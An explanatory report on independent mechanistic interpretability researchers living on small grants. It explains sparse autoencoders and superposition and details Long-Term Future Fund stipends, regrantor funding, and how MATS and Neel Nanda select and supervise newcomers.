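# Independent Interpretability Researchers Funded by Small Grants

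## What do these researchers study, and what makes them independent?

Independent interpretability researchers study the inner workings of neural networks on personal grants, usually stipends of a few months, with no employer or university behind the project. One of them, Logan Smith, received $40,000 every six months for two years from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-funded grantmaker that pays for a good deal of AI safety research. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues record these grants in the fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024. One stipend was for building language model tools to help other safety researchers, but the results the fund later celebrated came from different work. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues including Smith, describes a way to break the internal state of a small language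 model into parts that a person can often read. In October 2023, the fund gave Smith another $40,000 to continue that work, so it seems to have been backing Smith more than any particular plan.

The field that Smith moved into, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. This is needed because developers design only the training process, which sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights. Nobody writes down the procedure that those weights carry out. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name to Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, who introduced it in 2020 to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. The work is commonly compared to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

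Two successes illustrate what counts as an answer. Given the sequence ABABA, a language model will predict B, and researchers traced part of this behaviour to "induction heads", components that look back for an earlier A and attend to whatever came after it. Researchers also found that a small network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a Fourier transform, a method they recognised only in retrospect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) splits such work into three steps: dividing the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess. The sparse autoencoder is a tool for the first step, which proved unexpectedly hard.

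The label "mechanistic" also names a community, and in one common usage a paper is "mechanistic" because of who wrote it. Researchers in natural language processing had been publishing close analyses of language models' internals since 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newer community, which grew out of AI safety, rediscovered a number of those researchers' methods and findings. The LTFF's grantees belong to the newer community, and the fund paid for their interpretability work as safety research.

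### Features, neurons and overlap

A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into lists of numbers called activations. One can treat each list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the most important of these vectors is the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M, a small open model that Cunningham and colleagues used.

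A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the current word being a surname. Researchers work on the assumption that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, that the length of the vector along that direction gives the feature's strength, and that these vectors add up when several features are present. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

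Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, noted that counting any function of the input as a feature would include mixtures such as "cat plus car". Requiring features to be understandable to humans would exclude anything a protein-folding model has discovered that chemists have not. Elhage and colleagues settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still listed the nature of features among the most significant open questions.

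Neurons would be the convenient place to look. In the MLP, the part of each layer that passes every number separately through a nonlinear function, each entry of the vector is a neuron, and that separate treatment gives features some incentive to line up with single neurons. The residual stream offers no such incentive. One could scramble its axes with any invertible matrix, undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, and have a network that behaves identically. (Training does leave faint traces on the axes, but Cunningham and colleagues found those directions no easier to interpret than random ones.)

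Even where a network has neurons, they are often hard to interpret. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) illustrates one neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. They attribute this to superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

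A case with three features and two dimensions can be worked by hand. Give each feature an arrow of length one and set the arrows 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0)  f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)  f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The overlap between two arrows is their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For arrows of length one, this equals the cosine of the angle between them, which here is −1/2 for every pair. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). A later layer can read each feature by taking the dot product of that vector with each arrow, which gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The last two readings should be 0. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, corrects them and gives 1, 0 and 0.

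If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the vector is the sum of their arrows, (1/2, √3/2), and the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU correctly sets the third reading to zero, but each active feature has halved the other's reading. If all three are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the vector is (0, 0). An input with no active features gives the same vector, so no later layer can treat the two inputs differently.

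So the arrangement works only when features are rarely active together. If each feature appears independently on 1 input in 100, two or more coincide, and the triangle causes errors, on about 3 inputs in 10,000. Giving features 1 and 2 an axis each and dropping feature 3 would cause errors on every input that contains feature 3, or 100 in 10,000. If each feature is active on half of all inputs, two or more also coincide on half, and the triangle causes errors as often as dropping a feature does.

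Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements through training alone. They generated artificial inputs with known features and trained a network to compress them into a narrower layer (h = Wx) and then reconstruct the originals (x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)). With five features, two dimensions and every feature always present, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon have a positive overlap of about 0.31, which a ReLU alone does not remove, so the network learned a slightly negative b that cuts off small false readings. Without the ReLU, storing more features than there were dimensions never improved the reconstruction.

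The best layout for three equally important and equally rare features is the equilateral triangle in the example. Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets by dividing its squared length by the sum of its squared overlaps with every feature, including itself. Each corner of the triangle gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or two thirds of a dimension. Only n arrows can be mutually perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number that can be *nearly* perpendicular grows exponentially with n, so a 512-dimensional residual stream might hold many thousands of features.

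It is less certain how much of this carries over to real models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful. The assumption that each feature corresponds to a single direction has also weakened. Some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), though sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders, can still pick out local structure in them.

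### The sparse autoencoder

If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the standard statistical tools cannot find them all. Principal component analysis, for example, returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much smaller network with one hidden layer, can learn more. Researchers run the language model, without changing it, over a large body of text and save its activations at one chosen point. They then train the SAE to rebuild each saved vector from a few entries in a long list of learned directions, called the dictionary.

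In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, an activation vector x goes through two steps:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Each row of the matrix M is one dictionary direction fᵢ. The first step, the encoder, takes the dot product of x with every direction, adds an offset from b and sets negative results to zero, much as in the triangle example. A negative offset acts as a threshold. These values, c, are the strengths of the dictionary features. The second step rebuilds x as a sum of the directions weighted by these strengths. The researcher chooses the dictionary size as a multiple R of the dimension of x, so R = 2 on Pythia-70M gives 1,024 features for 512 dimensions. Both steps use the same M, on the expectation that the direction that detects a feature should also write it back. Sharing M also halves the memory needed.

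Training adjusts M and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one, which penalizes inaccuracy. The second is the L1 norm of c (here, the sum of the strengths) multiplied by a constant α that the researcher sets, which favors explanations with a small total strength.

The triangle shows why accurate reconstruction is not enough. Its three arrows sum to zero, so the vector (1, 0) equals both f₁ and 2f₁ + f₂ + f₃. The first combination has an L1 norm of 1 and the second has a norm of 4, so the penalty favours the first, which uses only one feature. If α were zero, the loss would not favour either one.

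The penalty makes the SAE underestimate every strength slightly. For a vector that consists of one feature at strength a, the loss is (a − c)² + αc, which is smallest at c = a − α/2. Training could also cut the penalty to a tenth without changing the rebuilt vector, by making every direction ten times longer and every strength ten times smaller. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by holding each row of M at a fixed length.

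Researchers describe a trained SAE by its reconstruction error and its L0, the average number of dictionary features active on a token. Raising the sparsity coefficient α lowers L0 but worsens the reconstruction, so a researcher has to choose a point on that curve. Cunningham and colleagues found that the curve is smooth, with no bend to suggest a natural choice. They took this as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists, but noted that confirming it would take many more experiments.

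The other quantity is the share of dead features, dictionary entries that never activate on any text and so waste capacity. Dead features can defeat the purpose of a large dictionary. When the group trained SAEs on MLP activations with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the features were active enough to study, which left fewer usable features than neurons. Using separate matrices for the encoder and decoder kept more features active.

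SAE training uses sparsity as a proxy for readability, which the loss doesn't measure directly. That the features turn out to be readable is an empirical finding. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a dictionary allowed to grow without limit would end up with one entry per data point, which would be perfectly sparse but useless as an explanation. The features also depend on the training text. SAEs trained on chat transcripts had a good feature for refusing harmful requests, which SAEs trained on ordinary web text generally lacked. The reconstructed vectors also lose information. In one test that Sharkey and colleagues cite, substituting reconstructions from a 16-million-entry dictionary into GPT-4 left it predicting text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing.

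### Who counts as independent

From here on, an independent researcher means someone who lives on a personal grant or stipend while doing the research, rather than a wage from an employer or university. This definition is based on income because affiliations can mislead. The 2023 sparse autoencoder paper, for example, lists an institution for almost every author on its title page, but its acknowledgements and the LTFF's records show that most of them had personal funding.

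| Author | Affiliation on the 2023 preprint | Personal support on record |
|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | EleutherAI, MATS | MATS; LTFF stipend |
| Aidan Ewart | EleutherAI, Bristol AI Safety Centre | LTFF stipend, part-time |
| Logan Smith (as "Logan Riggs") | EleutherAI | LTFF stipends |
| Robert Huben | none | Open Philanthropy grant |
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo Research | none |

EleutherAI is a nonprofit with some staff and many volunteers who do research under its name. MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) is a training programme that pairs newcomers with a research mentor. Open Philanthropy is a large foundation. Sharkey, who works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation with employees, is the only author who clearly falls outside the definition. The conference version of the paper, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), lists the author without an affiliation first, so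 the same work appears under two names.

The affiliations did bring practical support, though. The acknowledgements thank the cloud company CoreWeave for giving EleutherAI the computing for the project, and OpenAI for credits to run its models. EleutherAI lists *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* among its own papers. A grant paid Smith's rent, but Smith also had collaborators and resources beyond what the grant could buy.

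Applicants largely choose the label "independent" themselves. Zhang and colleagues explain that the purposes printed beside each grant are mostly the grantees' own descriptions, lightly edited. Sviatoslav Chalnev received two six-month stipends, in July 2023 and April 2024, for "independent interpretability research". MATS lists Chalnev as a fellow on a later paper, *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, by Chalnev, Siu and Conmy. Its last author, Arthur Conmy, works at Google DeepMind.

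Other grants in the same report went to researchers who were less clearly independent. The LTFF paid Bilal Chughtai for six months to study superposition in attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, under the supervision of Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and later to work with David Bau, a professor at Northeastern University. Zachary Furman's stipend was for research in Daniel Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne, and Matthias Dellago's covered a master's thesis on the interpretability of attention. All three count as independent because their income came from grants, but they hardly do in the looser sense of choosing their own problem and answering to nobody. For Furman and Dellago, a university supported the project in every respect but the stipend.

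The named recipient of a grant does not show whether a researcher is independent. The LTFF sent $50,000 to a company, AI Safety Support Ltd., to cover a stipend and expenses for one person, Jay Bailey, to join Joseph Bloom's interpretability project. The nonprofit FAR AI administered a grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn their work on steering language models into academic papers. In both cases an organisation handled the paperwork for individuals. Ashgro, a firm that does the same for others, received $100,000 for Timaeus to raise the pay of employees and contractors. Timaeus is an organisation with staff, so this report does not count its people as independent researchers, even though the money came from the same fund. The hardest case to classify is an anonymous grant of $275,000 for an interpretability platform, which covered a stipend, computing and contractors. The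 recipient may have begun as one person with a stipend, but someone who pays contractors is close to running an organisation.

Startups are easier to classify. Salaried staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote the direct forerunner of the 2023 paper, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, and tested the method on artificial data. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, later used sparse autoencoders as the basis for its work on Meta's Llama 3 model and cites both the Conjecture report and the stipend-funded paper as sources of the idea.

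## Who pays them, how much, and on what terms?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which closed in 2026, paid most of the stipends described so far. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263, for about $9.1 million in total. In 2023 its managers told prospective donors that they knew of no other funder connected with effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money to wherever it does the most good) that had made as many small grants in that time. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 per cent of the fund's money in 2022.

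### How the fund made a grant

Individuals could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund at any time, without an introduction. The fund asked for evidence that they had the skills for the proposed work, but earlier projects or an unusually strong application could serve as well as a degree. One fund manager took charge of each application, weighed the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average exceeded a threshold. Differences between scores far from the threshold meant little, because managers mostly considered how likely a grant was to clear it. In the discussion under the fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, one manager guessed that colleagues explicitly estimated a grant's value in 5 to 20 per cent of cases.

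Because the fund averages its managers' scores, one enthusiastic manager can get a grant approved despite colleagues' doubts. If the investigator gives a project 5 and two colleagues give it 2 each, the average is 3, which clears even the 2.9 that the fund required in the autumn of 2023. Three scores of 2.5 would not meet that threshold. According to Zhang and colleagues, the managers favoured this because they thought one person's strong excitement was better than general agreement at identifying the few grants with very large effects. One grant, for maintaining AI safety websites, passed a vote although two of the three managers who had examined it closely doubted that it met the bar.

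The same attitude helps explain one of the fund's larger interpretability awards, a year-long stipend of $220,000 for Alexander Turner, approved in April 2023. Turner proposed to work on a theory of how AI systems acquire values, and on the inner workings of systems that learn by trial and reward. Oliver Habryka, the manager who evaluated the application, disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of Turner's research. He still ranked the fund's grants to Turner among its best of recent years, because Turner's approach, which Habryka expected to be fruitless, had produced more of interest than Habryka had thought possible.

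In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2023) estimate that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. If a full-time year is 2,000 hours and applications kept arriving at the previous year's rate, staff had less than three and a half hours for each application, whether or not it was funded, including paperwork.

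In September 2023, the fund's managers estimated that applicants waited a median of about one month for an answer, and two months on average. Such a wait is awkward for someone living on a six-month grant, who has to apply for renewal well before having results to show. Some people waited much longer. One person who applied at the end of April 2023 wrote on the fund's public forum page that they had sent two emails over four months and received no reply, and a manager apologised.

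### What a stipend comes to

Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund aimed to pay about 70 per cent of what an applicant could earn for similar work in industry in the place where the applicant planned to live. They paid requests close to that figure and might adjust others, though they were more willing to cut a high request than raise a low one. The fund described the discount as a compromise that would let people take up the work without huge sacrifices, save money and discourage "grifters". It also paid some applicants only to learn, and its lawyers asked it to state that directing qualified people towards problems such as AI safety was one of its charitable purposes.

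A stipend of $40,000 for six months comes to $6,667 a month, or $80,000 a year if the fund renews it. Under the 70 per cent rule, that annual rate corresponds to an industry salary of about $114,000. The fund did not provide health insurance, an office or administrative help, so the recipient had to cover these, as well as rent and taxes, from the $6,667. Habryka thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40 per cent more than employees to make up for such costs, which would make the stipend equivalent to a salary of about $57,000 to $67,000. The fund's managers believed some recipients could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company.

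The managers also judged that working alone after MATS was harder on people than studying for a master's degree, because a university offers more company and better safeguards for mental health.

From May 2023 through March 2024, the fund paid out 141 grants totalling $5,363,105, an average of about $38,000 each. It accepted 19.3 per cent of all applications, or 23.7 per cent excluding those that managers rejected at a first glance. Judging by the figures for the year to March 2023, it funded about 30 per cent in that earlier period.

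The table below lists every grant in the report by Zhang and colleagues that pays for one person's research or study and whose stated purpose mentions interpretability, interpreting neural networks, sparse coding or sparse autoencoders. It includes Jay Bailey's grant, although a company received the money, and leaves out training courses, payments to teams and the $275,000 interpretability platform.

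| Size of grant | Number | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 3 | Cindy Wu ($5,004), anonymous ($7,400), Aidan Ewart ($7,929) |
| $20,000 to $39,999 | 6 | Keith Wynroe ($22,395), Matthias Dellago ($25,907), Chris Mathwin ($28,325), Sviatoslav Chalnev ($35,000), Hoagy Cunningham ($35,923), Lukas Fluri ($37,120) |
| $40,000 to $49,999 | 10 | Chalnev again, Zachary Furman, Joseph Kwon, Ross Nordby and Logan Smith ($40,000 each), Bilal Chughtai ($42,460 and $48,084), Yuxiao Li ($45,000), two anonymous ($48,000 and $48,423) |
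| $50,000 and over | 7 | Jay Bailey and Bryce Meyer ($50,000 each), Egg Syntax ($55,000), Danielle Ensign ($60,000), anonymous ($63,242), Nathaniel Monson ($70,000), Thomas Kwa ($75,000) |

The 26 grants range from $5,004 to $75,000, with a median of $40,000, and total about $1.06 million, roughly a fifth of what the fund paid out in the period. (Three date from April 2024, just after the period ends, but appear in the same report.) The true number of grants may be higher, because 13 other grantees, who received $529,819 between them, asked the fund to publish nothing about their grants. The rule also excludes some closely related grants, such as the $40,356 Oscar Balcells received to study the mechanisms by which chat models refuse requests, which many researchers would call interpretability.

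Of the 20 grants with a stated length, 15 last six months, four last four or five months, and Nordby's covers a year of part-time work. Monthly amounts vary much more, ranging from about $4,300 for Dellago to $12,500 for Kwa among the six-month grants, excluding Ewart's part-time one. Such variation is to be expected under the 70 per cent rule, which ties each stipend to the recipient's prospects and location rather than to the needs of the research. Li's grant is the only one of the 26 with a separate stated sum for computing, $10,000 on top of a $35,000 stipend.

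Of the grants that make up the $1.06 million, at least five were partly or wholly for the recipient to learn the field rather than do research. The largest of these, Monson's $70,000, was for six months of study towards a career in AI safety, with advice from a professor at the University of Maryland. One of Monson's goals was to solve one of 200 problems in a published list that Neel Nanda had compiled for newcomers.

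### A bar that moved with the bank balance

The fund's threshold for making a grant depended on how much cash it had and on the quality of the applications. In November 2022 it raised the minimum average score from 2.0 to 2.5 because less money was available for projects concerned with the long-term future. The higher threshold would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants it made earlier in 2022. Meanwhile, applications rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023.

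By July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had $992,871 in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month. Its managers put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that had cleared the bar, and soon raised the bar to 2.9. They attributed this partly to a wave of applications from people finishing MATS, who were often strong candidates and needed a quick answer. The fund was also trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which for a time replaced its direct grants with an offer of $2 for every $1 that other donors gave. EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, reported that donors had used up that offer, worth up to $3.5 million, by 21 December 2023. The bar peaked around September 2023 and had returned to roughly its early 2023 level by the spring of 2024.

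Linchuan Zhang described a kind of applicant whose success depended on these shifts. The applicant is a recent graduate, or someone with a fairly prominent mentor, who asks for 6 to 12 months' pay for a project that the mentor likes and the fund's managers do not. The applicant shows some evidence of commitment and above-average ability but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought that the typical application of this sort fell just above the bar of 2.0 and a little below the bar of 2.5, so it would have succeeded in October 2022 and failed two months later. Stronger applications were less affected, and one of the fictional examples that the fund gave donors in 2023 would have passed even at 2.9. It was a $120,000 stipend for a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning to spend a year on a new approach to interpretability.

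By spring 2024 the fund had also adopted a stricter standard for mechanistic interpretability alone. Zhang and colleagues explain that recent advances, some by the fund's own grantees, had attracted other funders and employers to the field, so additional LTFF money would make less difference there. The managers also wanted to encourage work on other approaches to safety. They called the change mild to moderate and said they remained broadly optimistic about the field.

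This reasoning is sound if the new money reaches the same people. Laboratories hire interpretability researchers who can already show results and are able to move or work to the laboratory's terms, whereas many of the LTFF's recipients were still learning or wanted to pursue an idea that no employer had asked for. However, the fund's managers did not value independence for its own sake. When asked why the fund made so few grants for AI policy, one manager wrote that a job at an existing organisation often suits an applicant better than working alone.

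Grants continued under the stricter standard. Longterm Wiki's *4-months stipend to apply mechanistic interpretability to a real-world application, hallucinations* reproduces an entry from the fund's database for a $60,000 grant to Balcells and Javier Ferrando Monsonís in July 2024, or $7,500 a month each. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary*, a list of lightly fictionalised cases that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected, includes an interpretability project. The project would replace parts of a sparse autoencoder with short, readable Python programs and measure how well the programs predicted what those parts did. It cost $6,000, and the applicant, who had published in major machine learning venues, had a full-time job in industry and would work on it only at weekends.

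### Regrantors and Lightspeed Grants

Two newer funding sources appeared in 2023, and neither relies on a standing committee to choose grants. One is Manifund, an online platform that gives budgets to "regrantors", who award the money at their own discretion. Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is a regrantor. Manifund's public ledger shows about $628,000 in deposits from the platform to Nanda's budget, another $29,000 from other users, and about $587,000 in payments out.

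Nanda's first three regrants, in 2024, all went to sparse autoencoders:

- $4,000 to "Train great open-source sparse autoencoders"
- $55,000 for "Independent research to improve SAEs", over four to six months
- $11,000 for a project to understand SAE features

The second of these is the closest to an LTFF stipend, though it paid more, at $9,000 to $14,000 a month. Later in 2024, Nanda gave $11,000 for one month of interpretability research on cases where a model's written reasoning does not reflect how it reached its answer.

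The amounts for individual projects in 2026 are smaller. Nanda gave $19,200 to a project on "subliminal learning", the transfer of traits between models through seemingly unrelated data. The project's title suggests that people Nanda was mentoring at MATS carried it out. Two other payments, $15,000 for "Interpretability research feb-jun" and $5,400 for "Interpretability research spring 2026", have only general titles. The $15,000 payment works out to $3,000 a month, less than half the LTFF's usual rate, so either the work was part-time or the recipient had other income.

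Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, was free to choose which work to fund and put most of the money into areas other than interpretability. Payments whose titles mention interpretability, sparse autoencoders or the software libraries TransformerLens and SAELens total about $124,000, or 21 per cent of the ledger. Nanda's largest regrant, $200,000, went to Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI.

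A regrantor who works in the field can judge a technical proposal without asking anyone. This is an advantage over the LTFF, where Zhang admitted to lacking the expertise to settle a dispute about the value of the fund's sparse autoencoder grants. But the applicant's prospects depend on one person's taste and on how much remains in that person's budget, which in Nanda's case was $69,225 in 2026. If the regrantor is also the applicant's mentor, the same person decides both what the applicant works on and whether the applicant gets paid.

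Lightspeed Grants, the other newcomer of 2023, used the S-Process, a method developed for both it and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes the method. Several evaluators each rank the projects, and each funder then chooses which evaluators to trust and how much weight to give them. If two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the amount each is giving away. For a $60,000 stipend, a funder giving away $2 million would pay $40,000 and one giving away $1 million would pay $20,000. An applicant needs to persuade some evaluators whom at least one funder trusts, and the other evaluators cannot veto the grant.

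### The money in 2025 and 2026

EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, paused its grantmaking from 1 June to 31 July 2025 and told applicants to apply by 9 May. The pause would have left anyone whose stipend ran out that summer with a funding gap. In 2026 the LTFF's managers decided to close the fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017.

One reason was that Caleb Parikh, the fund's lead, had been limiting the grants he would consider to suit the operations of the charity that housed the fund, and he no longer wanted to. He listed grants to individuals, such as independent researchers, among the kinds that were legally complex or risky for the charity. The managers also wanted to spend their time on other work, and they saw less need for the fund now that other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical safety research and career changes.

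The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million or so for existing applicants and other long-term projects, and $0.9 million to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund accepts applications from individuals at any time, and its grants will typically be below $150,000. But EA Funds argues to donors that the field has plenty of ways to find and train people and too few organisations for them to join. A person with a six-month plan is eligible, but the fund mainly hopes that small early grants will lead to new organisations.

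Much of the $2.8 million will pass through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka founded in 2026 and that also uses the S-Process. It is probably the largest new source of funding open to individuals. It expects to give $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold further rounds about every three months. Its funders include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Applicants do not need to be charities or live in the United States. The LTFF has already copied over the applications from nearly everyone who agreed.

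One application can now reach several funders, but some of the judges will be the same. Habryka and Parikh, both LTFF managers, will take part in the first round. A reader of the closing announcement thought many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers because the field is so small. The reader accepted this as unavoidable but wanted people to acknowledge it.

Other new funding suits independent interpretability researchers less well. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers $30,000 to $100,000, plus computing and desks in San Francisco or Berlin, and individuals may apply. But the institute strongly prefers people who will work in person at either site, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. The current call, which closes on 31 October 2026, covers locally owned computing, coordination between people and AI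 systems, and science that relies mainly on AI, but does not list interpretability. Decisions take about three months after the deadline, which is half the length of a typical stipend.

The UK government's Alignment Project pays £50,000 to £1 million per project. Its smallest award is larger than the LTFF's median interpretability grant, and the range suits a research group better than one person who needs six months of living expenses.

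Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has more money than any of these funds, but it was hard for individuals to approach in 2023. It had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants and no open call for such research. Zhang and colleagues estimated that only about 10 per cent of the LTFF's stronger applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. Open Philanthropy has since invited technical safety proposals.

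Small donors, whose gifts kept the LTFF going in 2023, will be slower to reach its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can, a charity that directs donations to funds it has vetted, used to rely on the LTFF and one other fund to allocate money for reducing catastrophic risks, and both are closing. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, it does not extend its good opinion of the LTFF to the new team, and it plans to evaluate the new fund in early 2027. Until then, the fund has a seed grant of about $1 million and whatever it can raise for itself. The grant is slightly less than the LTFF awarded in interpretability stipends alone between June 2023 and April 2024, and it also has to cover AI governance, forecasting and the rest of AI safety.

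## Who trains and supervises them?

Many of the people whose applications strained the LTFF's budget in 2023 had just finished MATS. A newcomer usually studies alone or takes a short course, then spends about three months on a mentored project at MATS or a similar programme. After an extension of some months, the researcher applies for a personal grant to continue alone. Not everyone follows this order. Jay Bailey, a software engineer from Brisbane, began with an LTFF grant to study full-time until early 2023, and later joined Joseph Bloom's interpretability project. He decided in advance to leave the field if he could not find a job in it and funders turned him down twice.

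Researchers can study alone because much of the teaching material is free. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London, publishes its whole curriculum, according to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Participants need Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and ARENA pays for their travel, accommodation and meals. Its ninth round ran from 5 October to 6 November 2026. ARENA mostly teaches technique, while AI Safety Camp puts newcomers straight into small teams with a research project. The camp's current application window runs from 13 to 29 November 2026.

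### Getting into MATS

MATS took 63 of its 429 applicants (15 per cent) for winter 2023–24. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants and 126 offers (5.7 per cent) for summer 2026. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors in that cohort, the largest so far. MATS has since moved from two cohorts a year to three.

Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. In the summer of 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers a higher stipend of $6,400 a month, again with housing and meals. Logan Smith's LTFF stipend was slightly higher, but Smith had to pay rent from it.

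MATS cut its pay from $40 to $30 an hour after the summer of 2023, when a survey showed that 35 per cent of the alumni who answered would have taken part for free. MATS acknowledges a weakness in the survey, which could not reach people who had stayed away because of the pay. The cut allowed MATS to take about 18 more people.

The summer 2026 round was also the first in which MATS reviewed applications centrally. A language model screened out the weakest and then graded the rest against a rubric. For empirical research, which includes interpretability, the grade was

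score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied an applicant's research mark by 0.6 if their experience was distant from the research they wanted to join. An applicant who got 8 for everything would score 8 overall with directly relevant experience, but 6.4 with experience in a distant field. MATS then sent the top-scoring applicants to the mentors, who ranked the people they wanted.

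It is doubtful how well this selection process identifies good researchers. Across five cohorts, MATS (2026) found that nothing in the applications explained more than about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, though the figure was a third in one cohort and 8 per cent in another. Scores on a timed programming test predicted who got in but were unrelated to how mentors later judged their work.

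Interpretability's share of MATS has varied widely. In summer 2023, a fifth of final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, by MATS's count. The following winter, 52 per cent of presentations involved interpretability of any kind, and the organisers decided that this was too much for a programme big enough to shape the whole field. They reduced the share for winter 2025 in favour of evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and of oversight and control. MATS gives no percentage for the new share, and in 2026 it groups interpretability with much else under a broad "empirical" heading, so the present figure is unclear. The programme has grown, but newcomers who want to do this work now compete for a smaller share of it.

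MATS considers mentors' time its main constraint. In the winter of 2023–24, mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each fellow. Ninety-five per cent of mentors said that taking on one more person would have slowed their own research.

### How Neel Nanda picks and supervises people

Nanda, whose stream has trained many of the newcomers to interpretability, runs his own admissions. For the round that closed on 29 August 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they chose, then submitted a write-up, according to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*. He wanted to see a hypothesis, the evidence for and against it, and a clear account of both, and ideally to learn something from the application.

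About 32 candidates then went through five weeks of paid online training. They spent three weeks part-time on reading, talks and miniature projects, and two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. The eight or so with the best sprint projects went on to 12 weeks in Berkeley. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced that the following round would keep the five weeks and the 32 places.

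This is an expensive way to choose people, but it tests them on something close to the job. Five of Nanda's eight scholars in an earlier 2025 cohort had little experience of interpretability. Limited evidence also suggests that he chooses differently from everyone else. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, 14 people from his training failed the central MATS review for summer 2026, but mentors still ranked 57 per cent of them as people they wanted, against 11 per cent of the other low scorers whom MATS let through. Most of the 14 got back in through Nanda's own process, though, so the comparison mainly shows a difference in taste. Nobody has yet measured how those people performed.

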